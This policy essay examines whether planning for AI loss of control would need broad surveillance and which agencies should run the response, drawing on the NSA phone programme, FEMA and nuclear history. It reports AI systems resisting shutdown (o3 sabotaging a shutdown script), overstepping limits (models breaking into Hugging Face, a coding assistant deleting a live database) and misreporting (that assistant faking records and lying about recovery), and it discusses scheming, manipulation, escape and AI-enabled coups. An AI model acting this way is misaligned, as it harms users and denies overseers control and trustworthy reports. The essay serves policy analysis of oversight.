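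This history gives little reason to worry about the parts of a plan that involve no special powers. In 1914, the War Book served mostly to instruct each department on whom to contact and what to send. The FBI's lists show that a secret list of people to detain can do harm even if it has no legal force, but a list of duty officers to telephone doesn't carry that danger.

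## Would watching for a loss of control require broad surveillance?

To stop a runaway AI system, officials must know that a model is acting outside its instructions, which machines it is running on, and who controls those machines. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, each company had part of this information, and neither had monitored the public to get it.

People who object to planning fear that it would lead to broad surveillance. A plan that promises early warning gives officials a reason to monitor more and more places, and eventually what ordinary people type into their computers. How much surveillance early warning would require depends on what each kind of monitoring can detect.

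### Six things a government could monitor

The table runs from the least intrusive kind of monitoring to the most.

| Object of monitoring | What it could reveal about a loss of control | Whose privacy it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' incident reports | A model that disobeyed its operators or left its test environment | Developers and their staff |
| Large chip clusters | Who is able to train a frontier model | A small number of companies and governments |
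| Cloud customers' identities | Who rented the machines that a runaway model is using | Every business or person who rents computing power above a set amount |
| Chip location | Whether chips are where their owner says they are | Chip owners, including individuals if the rule covers home computers |
| Network traffic | A model copying itself elsewhere or contacting unfamiliar servers | A data centre's customers, or everyone if it covers public networks |
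| Individual users' activity | A model manipulating people, or someone running a dangerous model at home | Anyone who uses a computer |

Incident reports give the most direct evidence of misbehaviour and don't have to identify any customer. But they depend on the developer noticing the problem and being willing to report it, so RAND suggests mandatory reporting and protection for employees who speak up.

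Monitoring large clusters affects very few people. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, required reports from anyone with a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed took roughly 100,000 of the best AI chips of the time. But clusters of this size are for training. A finished model can run on one server or a few, so an escaped copy could operate far below any threshold designed to catch training.

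Knowing who rents a machine gives officials someone to call, but if a model had stolen the account, they would reach the wrong person. Location checks give only a rough position. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to go both ways, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. This can help expose smuggling, but it doesn't show what the chip is computing.

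How intrusive network monitoring is depends largely on where it happens. The weights of a large model can fill a terabyte or more, and a data centre's operator can notice that much data leaving the building without reading any of it. Inspecting messages on public networks would subject everyone who uses those networks to surveillance, and encryption would still hide most of what officials wanted to see.

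Watching individual users is the most intrusive method and would also produce the most false alarms. If software checked a billion conversations a day and wrongly flagged only one in 100,000, investigators would still face 10,000 false alarms every day, and there might be no real loss of control for years.

### Borrowing a method from military intelligence

The most detailed proposal for early warning is in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. It adapts "indications and warning", a method that American intelligence analysts developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. Analysts first list the things an enemy would probably do before attacking (indicators), then look for evidence that any of them are happening (indications).

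The proposal has seven indicators:

- **Scheming:** a model secretly pursues its own goal while appearing to follow instructions.
- **Manipulation:** it exploits vulnerable people, or works with other AI systems to get around human control.
- **Deception:** it systematically gives people false beliefs.
- **Self-preservation:** it tries to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** it obtains access, permissions or outside help that nobody granted it.
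- **Goal misgeneralisation:** it competently pursues the wrong goal because that goal looked right in training.
- **Drift:** its safe behaviour gradually wears away after release.

Warning levels run from 0 to 5. At Level 1, researchers have seen the indicators only in experiments. At Level 2, there have been isolated incidents in real use, and at Level 3, the incidents form a consistent pattern. At Level 4, they are widespread and have done measurable harm. At Level 5, the means of control have failed.

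So far, watching for a loss of control has not involved surveillance. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues draw on published experiments, companies' own tests, a public database of AI incidents and discussions with experts. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials. In a real incident in 2025, a coding assistant deleted a company's live database against explicit instructions, created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the damage and falsely claimed nobody could restore the data.

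They also think testing future models before release will not be enough, and call for continuous monitoring afterwards with "persistent telemetry", meaning data that systems in use send back automatically. They do not name an agency to collect this data or set limits on what it could keep. The institute itself plans to keep tracking the risk, but it is a think tank that reads papers, which is very different from a government office receiving a constant stream of data.

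The telemetry would be more intrusive for some indicators than for others. Signs of scheming and drift, such as gaps in a model's recorded reasoning or unlogged changes to the model, would mostly be in the developer's own records. A cloud provider can see signs of unauthorised resource acquisition, such as unusual network connections and requests for permission.

Manipulation and deception are harder to detect without looking at users. The proposal cites an experiment in which models learned to manipulate vulnerable users, even when these were only 2 percent of the total, and behaved properly with everyone else. Tests with typical users would miss this, so someone would have to compare how a model responds to different kinds of users. A developer could do that with its own records and report only the totals. An agency doing the same would need the conversations and some knowledge of who was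 vulnerable.

The warning levels would also need tighter definitions before a government used them as a trigger. By the institute's own reading, the coding assistant showed three indicators at once, strategically hid what it had done, and caused measurable harm. Those are all features of Level 4, which the scale labels "severe". The deletion of one company's database clearly lacks only one Level 4 feature, which is that incidents be widespread, and the wording leaves unclear whether every feature must be present. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say what level the world has reached.

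### The argument for watching everyone

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers a much more extreme kind of monitoring. It compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been harmless or mixed in their effects, but one could be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Threats of punishment would not be enough, because a few people would want to destroy a city whatever happened to them. If even one person in a million were like this, there would be thousands of them. To survive, states would have to watch everyone closely enough to stop attacks while people were still preparing them.

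The paper describes one way this might work, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to the cloud. AI software looks for suspicious activity and alerts an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of the world's economic output.

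Bostrom discusses building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, because it would take years to build and a government might learn of a dangerous invention only hours or days before someone used it. He admits that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch the system on. He also suggests that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. This resembles Voigt's case for writing emergency rules early.

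Bostrom's paper leaves aside most of the arguments against surveillance and does not reach an overall verdict on whether governments should do this. He told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, weighed the costs and benefits and concluded that worldwide surveillance was not a good idea as things stood.

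Bostrom's case for watching individuals also fits AI loss of control less well than critics of planning tend to assume, because it is mainly about technologies that let a single person cause mass destruction. A footnote in the paper puts a race to build superintelligent AI in a different category, in which competition pushes a few powerful actors to take risks. Bostrom doubts that domestic surveillance would help much there and thinks it could make matters worse. In an accident at a well-meaning developer, nobody intends harm, and the paper suggests that more caution by the people involved could help prevent dangers of that kind. Bostrom's reasoning would justify watching ordinary people only if they could run a model capable of causing a catastrophe.

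### Cheap models and the case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree that powerful AI will spread widely, but see this as a reason against surveillance. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue against "nonproliferation", the policy of keeping powerful AI in a few hands. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, they say, and better methods and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost. As training gets cheaper, it can happen in more places, which makes watching data centres less practical. A government that still wanted to keep control would need "increasingly draconian measures".

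The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) describes how, to enforce nonproliferation fully, a government would have to restrict models whose weights anyone can download, then limit paid access to the strongest models, and use licences to decide what companies could release. The paper asks supporters of such measures to say in advance where they would stop.

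The 2026 essay also proposes three signs that an intervention is extraordinary: it acts on expected harm instead of harm that has already happened, it restricts people not directly responsible for the harm, or it bypasses the normal process of government. Monitoring everyone's conversations would show the first two signs even if a legislature approved it, while a law requiring developers to report accidents involving their own models would show none.

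The historical evidence for the slippery slope is mixed. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first version would have made it a crime to publish any bomb-making instructions online. That version was too broad, and Congress narrowed it before passing it to cover only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to nonproliferation. A resilient system can absorb harm and keep working. The internet's defenders fought computer worms by writing safer software, repairing flaws faster and paying people to report them, rather than by restricting who could own a computer. The same approach to AI would mean helping hospitals, schools and power grids find their weaknesses before an attacker does. These measures work whether the attacker is a criminal or a runaway model, so nobody needs to know in advance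 which it will be.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan repeated the argument in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which also announced a new research organisation. They now describe AI as potentially transformative and expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central.

That neglect may be easing. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". However, funding takes time to produce protection. In December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warned in *Load-Bearing* that AI was spreading through American critical infrastructure faster than anyone could guard against the risks.

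Resilience is only a partial alternative to monitoring. A well-defended hospital can survive an attack by a runaway model, but its defences will not find the model or switch it off. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of their proposals, including open releases of models, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Someone who expects AI to become far more dangerous can still accept much of their advice. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, calls their view of AI "deeply wrong" but says their policy conclusions may be correct.

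*AI as Normal Technology* recommends early warning systems, reports of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. These measures would be familiar to RAND's planners, so both sides accept the least intrusive kind of monitoring. They disagree about whether a government that started with such measures would later go further.

### The telephone records programme

In the United States, a narrow power to collect records has already become a very broad one. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. At first the president authorised the collection, renewing his authorisation every 30 to 45 days. In May 2006 the government persuaded the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works mostly in secret, to approve it under section 215 of the Patriot Act. Congress had written that section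 to let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation.

Under the court's orders, certain telephone companies had to hand over nearly all their call records every day. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. These details come from *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014), testimony to Congress by the chairman of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The board, an independent federal agency, investigated the programme after Edward Snowden revealed it in June 2013.

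As a safeguard, the programme let analysts start a search only from a phone number that one of 22 designated officials reasonably suspected was linked to terrorism. But analysts could then look at everyone who had been in contact with that number, those people's contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each person had 100 contacts, with no overlap, one number would lead to about a million people. From 2012 the NSA ran these searches automatically and put the results in a separate database.

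In January 2014 the board concluded that section 215 did not authorise the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. The records had no connection to a specific investigation when the NSA collected them. The law covered records that companies already had, not a daily supply of new ones, and it allowed the FBI to collect them, not the NSA. The government had also stretched the word "relevant" almost without limit. Techdirt's *Federal Civil Liberties Board To Issue Scathing Condemnation Of Bulk Metadata Program* quotes the board's summary of the government's position, that "essentially all telephone records are relevant to essentially all international terrorism investigations".

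The NSA's phone records programme also seems to have achieved very little. The board could not find one case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, according to the ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*. The members split three to two on this conclusion. Rappler reported that the board also warned that journalists' sources might stay silent for fear that their calls could expose them.

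The USA Freedom Act of 2015 barred the government from using this power for bulk collection, which ended the programme, according to a later report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The act allowed a narrower replacement, which the NSA stopped using in 2019 after receiving records it was not entitled to.

The case strongly supports the fear that monitoring spreads. A power to obtain particular records grew to cover almost everyone's records, without Congress passing a new law to authorise this. The expansion didn't require bad intentions, as the board found no significant deliberate misuse and attributed the programme's repeated breaches of the court's rules to its size and technical complexity. The surveillance court issued no opinion explaining why it thought the programme was legal until August 2013, after the leak and more than seven years after first approving it.

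It is less clear which kinds of AI monitoring the case should make people worry about. Telephone companies already held the records, so collecting all of them was almost as easy as collecting a few. A register of large chip clusters, by contrast, contains nothing about the general public, however broadly an official interprets the law. The closest parallel to the telephone records is the record of what people ask AI models. A few developers hold the conversations of hundreds of millions of people and receive more every day. If a law let an agency demand anything "relevant to detecting a loss of control", a lawyer could argue that every conversation qualified, since nobody knows beforehand which ones will show a model misbehaving.

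### Can monitoring stop at chips and companies?

Supporters of planning can answer that they need only a small part of this information. The companies that train frontier models are few and well known, and so are most of the places with enough chips to do it. Bostrom similarly suggests that in biology, governments could track key materials, monitor certain laboratories and require suppliers to check their customers before attempting anything like universal surveillance. The equivalent for AI would be to monitor only the largest clusters and developers.

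The July 2026 incident is some evidence that incident reporting could work without broad surveillance. The useful information was inside OpenAI and in Hugging Face's security logs, and an incident report from each company would probably have connected the two sooner. But the models had come from a large developer and broken into a company with a capable security team. A small business might not have noticed the intrusion.

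Monitoring can also expose less information than people expect. For example, a developer could keep its training records and give an inspector only a cryptographic fingerprint of them, a short code that changes if the records change. If something went wrong later, the inspector could ask to see the records and use the fingerprint to check that the company had not altered them. Until then, the inspector would learn nothing about the model or its users.

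Bostrom's version of this idea is "structured transparency", a system that works only if several independent parties give permission and that shows each official only what they need. Bostrom leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this. The telephone programme gives some reason for doubt, since it covered nearly everyone despite having approval rules and a supervising court. Its rules mostly governed how analysts searched records the NSA had already collected. Leaving the records with the companies is a stronger protection, because an agency can't search records it has never received.

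Small models are harder to monitor because a threshold based on computing power works only while dangerous models need a lot of it. As that requirement falls, a government can either keep the threshold and miss some dangerous models, or lower it and monitor many more people. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Neither developers nor cloud providers can see what a downloaded model does on its user's own hardware.

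Monitoring frontier models would still have some value, because dangerous abilities usually appear first in the largest models. If a developer reports that its newest model can escape test environments, software companies and hospitals have a few months to prepare before weaker models can do the same. This warning doesn't require watching home computers, and it gives people working on resilience a specific threat to plan for.

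Monitoring only the largest developers and data centres would not catch a modified model that escapes from a hobbyist's machine. To do that reliably, a government would have to know what people run on their own hardware, and the objection to surveillance is right in that case. A plan that promises to detect every loss of control commits officials to that kind of monitoring. They can avoid it by promising only to watch those developers and data centres and to rely on victims of intrusions to report other cases.

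## What happens if security agencies run the response?

Even a government that monitors only the largest developers needs an office to receive their reports and decide what to do about them. A security agency is an obvious choice, because it already tracks hackers, keeps secrets and is staffed around the clock. But it could also gain influence over AI long before any emergency and keep that influence afterwards.

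### What an agency gains by owning the plan

Suppose a government asks its signals intelligence agency, which intercepts foreign communications, to maintain the plan for a loss of control. The agency needs staff for this, so it asks for a budget. The staff cannot judge how dangerous a model is without using it, so they ask developers for access. What they learn about a model's weaknesses could help an attacker, so they classify it. Almost any decision about AI, from chip exports to open releases, could affect the plan, so other departments begin consulting the agency on those decisions too.

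Each of these steps is sensible by itself, and none requires anyone to be ambitious. A civil agency would gain money and influence in much the same way. But a security agency can also decide who sees its evidence, and other departments find it hard to dispute evidence they cannot read.

Access to models already differs between American agencies. In April 2026, Anthropic was withholding its Mythos Preview model from the public because the model was skilled at hacking. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Commerce Department's testing centre could use it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps hospitals and utilities protect their networks, could not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models."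 Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that this could mean anything from buying an ordinary service to testing a model on classified networks.

Officials can also gain influence without a formal role. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent does not directly oversee AI testing, yet Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's model to him.

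### Who has these jobs now

No American agency is in charge of responding to a loss of control. Several have part of the job, and the security agencies' part grew during 2026.

The main reason is the White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which created the voluntary review of new models. It gives the work to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, which must consult the Commerce Department but do not need its agreement. They maintain a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can hack, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

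Only some of this is voluntary. Christopher Koopman, head of the technology think tank Abundance Institute, pointed out that a developer can refuse to hand over a model but cannot refuse the designation. The NSA makes that decision "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). The order attaches no penalty to being designated, but ten days later the government took Anthropic's models away from the public, which gave other developers a reason to cooperate.

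Critics on both the right and the left concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* argued this in June 2026. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* added that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 widely only after the administration agreed. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more favourable, and argues that any workable mandatory system would need a government benchmark like the one in the order.

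The Commerce Department's testing centre, the most natural civilian home for this work, has meanwhile weakened. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and has no permanent director. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some people think this arrangement could bring the centre more attention and money, while others fear that the White House will tone down the centre's findings.

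In October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI and put the country's intelligence chief in charge (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). He did not explain what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security the decision to shut down a model.

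California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to a civil agency, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires. The law doesn't let the office switch a model off. Reportable incidents include a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Developers normally have 15 days to report, but if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

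Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the science and technology department. It tests models but cannot give orders to developers. In February 2025, ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and told it to focus on risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and not to work on bias or freedom of speech. Civil and security work overlap in Britain too. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through the institute.

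A civil agency is not necessarily open. China's framework, which groups AI incidents with natural disasters, is formally civil, but the country's main regulator of generative AI, the Cyberspace Administration, also censors the internet.

### Secrecy

Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, describes the danger of secrecy in *The Double Black Box* (2025). The title refers to AI models, whose outputs even their developers cannot fully explain, and to national security work, most of which is classified. When an agency uses AI in secret, legislators, judges and journalists have to check a system that they cannot see and that its own users do not fully understand. Judges also tend to defer to the executive on security, and people who cannot find out what an agency did will struggle to bring a case.

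Deeks is mainly concerned with governments' own use of AI, for example in surveillance or choosing military targets. In a loss of control, the agency would usually be judging a company's model. The company knows the model well and can hire lawyers, so the agency would have less of an advantage over it. Customers and outside researchers would be at nearly as great a disadvantage as the people Deeks has in mind.

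The review created by the June order has already become very secretive. Officials finished the detailed framework in August, but the White House had still not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to produce the most important ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Officials were also secretive about the summer's escapes. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the White House was working with companies on secret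 safety measures, and that lawmakers called its approach "ad-hoc".

The Commerce centre also published much less. In June officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter that month, pointing out that the centre's earlier reports had warned businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He also called the NSA's expertise critical and wanted the NSA and the centre to work together.

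Some of these decisions were made outside the security agencies. The letter refusing to provide the documents came from the National Cyber Director's office, which is part of the White House, and a president who wants secrecy can also impose it on a civilian agency. The choice of agency still matters because a standards institute usually publishes its work by default, whereas NSA staff usually need a reason to do so.

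Some secrecy is necessary to stop dangerous techniques from spreading. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts this and thinks it reasonable in principle for governments to review models before release. De Mooy cites export controls on encryption as an example of a better balance. For decades the government published the key length at which its rules applied, so companies knew their obligations, but kept its assessment methods classified. De Mooy would similarly keep technical findings secret but publish what triggers a review, how long reviews last and how they end, which would not help a hacker much. Developers would also be able to appeal.

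Publishing the trigger would matter even more in a loss of control. Outsiders could challenge the government in the June dispute because they could try the same prompts on other models. They could not check the results of a classified test that way.

### From accidents to adversaries

When a problem involves both accidents and attackers, security agencies will probably spend most of their time on the attackers, because they exist to deal with enemies, are trained to do so, and have superiors who ask about them.

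The June order fits this pattern. Its benchmark measures hacking skill, and the order does not mention models that act against their operators' wishes. The benchmark is still relevant to such models, since a model needs some hacking skill to break out of a test environment. But the review takes place shortly before release, while OpenAI's models escaped during the company's own testing, so a developer could comply fully with the order and still have an accident like that one.

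The Commerce centre's remit has a similar gap. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* tells staff to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to assess adversaries' AI systems, but does not mention loss of control. One of the few recent reports on the centre's website concerns GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the reported order to stop publishing. However, concern about China can also draw officials' attention back to loss of control. In August, Khanna (2026) sent the Commerce Department a letter quoting a researcher's warning that the Chinese model Kimi K3 lacked the guardrails to stop it escaping from a test environment.

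The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it decides which models are dangerous enough to need review and wants to use the best ones itself. It has been testing Mythos on American military networks and assessing how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to current and former officials interviewed by *The New York Times* and cited by Defense One. An agency that relies on a model for this work may hesitate to recommend switching it off.

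In Britain, though, adding "security" to an agency's name evidently didn't end its work on accidents. Five months after the change, the AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control. The institute did narrow its work, but the topics it dropped were bias and free speech.

### A few officials with the strongest AI

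Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) makes the most far-reaching argument against concentrating control. Forethought, a research organisation, considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. At present even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Forethought thinks advanced AI could remove this check in three ways:

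- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them alone.
- Someone could build hidden loyalties into AI systems, which could then pass them on to the systems they help to design.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful AI and use it to plan or carry out a coup.

A plan for loss of control is most likely to contribute to exclusive access. Officials might order companies to switch off every copy of a dangerous model while a security agency keeps one running, to study it or to hunt for escaped copies. Meanwhile, the agency would have a capability nobody else had, and it would also advise on when the emergency was over.

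The events of June 2026 give only slight support to this fear. The government chose which organisations got Mythos 5 back first, and De Mooy notes that it published no criteria for the choice. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving early access to the Republican National Committee before an election and refusing it to the Democrats, but offers no evidence that anyone has tried this. Defense One reports that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 because of the export dispute, although critics would have expected the order to strengthen the agency.

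Forethought's own conclusions are less hostile to planning than the argument suggests. Besides heads of state and military officials, it considers the leaders of AI companies likely to attempt such a coup, so keeping the government out would not remove the danger. Its recommendations include *more* government oversight of frontier developers, with technical experts working for the legislature as well as the executive. It also recommends that:

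- developers audit their models for hidden loyalties and share new capabilities with several independent parties;
- armed forces buy AI systems from more than one supplier;
- no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup;
- governments avoid putting all AI development into one project unless they need to in order to reduce other risks.

A June 2026 government directive already encourages American security agencies to use several AI suppliers, though its stated purpose is to avoid depending on one company.

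*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes safeguards in case a government centralises AI development. They include a board of technical experts with legal power to block the training of new models, a protected way for staff to object, and a plan for responding if insiders try to seize power. A security agency could add the last two to its loss-of-control plan without any new law.

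Forethought acknowledges that this argument concerns AI much more capable than the models of April 2025, and no one has yet attempted a coup of this kind. The argument is still relevant to an agency's powers today, because it would be hard to take control of a model away from officials who had come to rely on it.

### Who should control the atom?

The United States had a similar debate about nuclear energy after the Second World War. In October 1945, members of Congress introduced the May–Johnson bill, which War Department lawyers had drafted. It would have allowed serving officers to run a new atomic energy commission and imposed long prison sentences for breaches of secrecy. The House committee at first planned a single day of hearings. Scientists who had built the bomb travelled to Washington to oppose the bill, arguing that military control would cripple research.

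Senator Brien McMahon proposed an all-civilian commission. In February 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had sought atomic secrets, and support for a military role grew. Congress compromised by keeping the commission civilian and adding a committee of officers to advise it. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act that August.

The scientists won the argument over who would be in charge but lost the one over secrecy. Under the act, information about making nuclear weapons was secret as soon as anyone produced it, without an official having to classify it. The maximum penalty for disclosing it with intent to harm the country was death. In April 1947 an official of the new civilian commission told staff to classify documents about human experiments if they might damage public opinion or lead to lawsuits. During the 1950s the commission repeatedly reassured people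 living downwind of its Nevada test site that the fallout was not dangerous.

Civilian control made some difference. In 1948 Truman refused to give the armed forces custody of nuclear weapons, which stayed with the Atomic Energy Commission for several more years. The commission also supplied radioactive materials to hospitals and laboratories. But Congress had asked it to produce weapons, and the country had more than 18,000 of them by 1960. Congress had also asked it to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and abolished it in 1974 largely because the two jobs conflicted.

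Nobody can know how a military-run commission would have behaved, but the episode suggests that a civilian agency with strict secrecy rules and a security mission will do much of what critics fear from a security agency. An AI plan that put the Commerce Department in charge but classified everything would probably have the same problem.

### FEMA and Homeland Security

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) is a better test of whether priorities drift. It was independent until March 2003, when it became part of the new Department of Homeland Security, which Congress had created in response to the September 11 attacks. Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in August 2005, killing more than a thousand people, and FEMA's response was slow and disorganised.

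In July 2005, before the storm, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the department's grants to local emergency services. It found that almost three of every four dollars that year went to programmes with an explicit focus on terrorism. Of the 15 scenarios that the department used for planning, 12 were terrorist attacks and one was a major hurricane. After Katrina, a Senate investigation found that FEMA had also gone into the storm with many posts vacant and had lost influence over preparedness.

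Some of the drift did little harm because, as the GAO noted, the same ambulances and radios are useful after a bomb or a flood. FEMA was also already part of the department when it handled four Florida hurricanes in 2004 without a comparable failure.

FEMA's independence had not guaranteed good performance either. The agency responded badly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it still devoted much of its effort to secret preparations for nuclear war. It improved after 1993 under James Lee Witt, an experienced emergency manager who made natural disasters the priority.

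Congress kept FEMA inside the Department of Homeland Security after Hurricane Katrina. A 2006 law gave FEMA back its preparedness work, required its head to have experience in emergency management and limited the secretary's power to reorganise it. In 2009 the department's inspector general advised against moving FEMA out, partly because another move would be disruptive.

The case supports the fear that a department mainly concerned with enemies will give accidents lower priority. It also shows that outsiders can measure this if budgets and planning scenarios are public. For AI, an auditor could count how many of an agency's exercises begin with an accident and how many with a foreign attack.

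### Why security agencies might do it better

Supporters of a role for security agencies can point to their staff's expertise. Few civil servants know how to trace an intruder through hundreds of networks, and many of those who do work for agencies like the NSA. These agencies also have buildings where staff can examine a stolen or dangerous model without exposing it to foreign spies. Developers may share more with an agency that is used to keeping secrets than with one whose emails journalists can request.

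Security agencies can also send urgent warnings quickly. In 1959 the United States set up the CRITIC system to send urgent intelligence to the president and other leaders. According to a declassified report cited by Hastings-Woodhouse, critical messages had previously taken nine and a half hours to reach the White House. Within a year they took less than an hour. The NSA ran the network, which automatically sent critical messages ahead of less urgent traffic. A new civil office would need years to build something comparable.

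Civil bodies are more capable than this comparison implies. California's emergency office and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both run warning centres 24 hours a day. The Commerce centre's main weakness is its budget, which Congress could increase. But more money would not quickly provide people with security clearances or experience of tracking hackers, so the stronger argument for using security agencies is their staff.

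*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) contains the most detailed design for a response system that treats AI as a security matter. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk of harms such as a major cyberattack or a loss of control. Anything that weakened a claim in this document would count as an incident, even if nobody had been hurt. If a developer had claimed that a model could not help an amateur find software flaws, and an amateur then used it to find one, the developer would have to report this as an incident.

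The developer would have 24 hours after discovering an incident to notify a government agency, which could coordinate emergency containment. The agency could then examine the model and its documentation to find the cause, and require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. This definition is much more precise than most others of loss of control, but it depends on developers writing ambitious claims, since a vague claim is hard to weaken. The proposal also covers only models that the public can already use, so it would have missed OpenAI's accident during testing. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such documents for internal use too.

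Ortega justifies each part by pointing to American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. These rules are good evidence that compulsory reporting can work alongside security concerns, but weaker evidence for putting a security agency in charge, because civil bodies lead in all three fields. The FBI, for example, checks the backgrounds of people who want to handle the most dangerous pathogens, but health and agriculture officials run the programme. Ortega does not say which agency should lead on AI.

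Support for mandatory reporting grew after the incidents of summer 2026. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI argued that voluntary reports had not been enough, and called for mandatory reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents, and clearly defined government capabilities to respond. Either a civilian or a security agency could be put in charge of any of these.

### Sharing the job

| Who leads | Main advantage | Main danger | Example |
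|---|---|---|---|
| Civil agency | Can publish its findings and focus on accidents | Too little money, expertise or access to secret intelligence | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Security agency | Has skilled staff, secure buildings and fast communications | Secrecy, and more attention to enemies than to accidents | The NSA's role in reviewing models |
| Civil agency with security support | Each does the work it is best at | Disputes over who is in charge | American air-crash investigations |

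The third arrangement has the best record, but it needs a rule for deciding who leads. When TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in 1996, killing all 230 people on board, the FBI suspected a bomb or a missile. It investigated alongside the National Transportation Safety Board, the civil agency that studies crashes, and the two clashed over access to witnesses and evidence. After 16 months, the FBI had found no sign of a crime. The board concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in a tank, probably after a short circuit.

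In 2000, Congress clarified that the safety board leads a crash investigation unless the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chair, concludes that someone may have caused the crash deliberately. In that case, the FBI takes over. A similar rule for AI would leave most losses of control with a civil agency, because no person intends them. The NSA could still help find escaped copies of a model without taking charge of the investigation.

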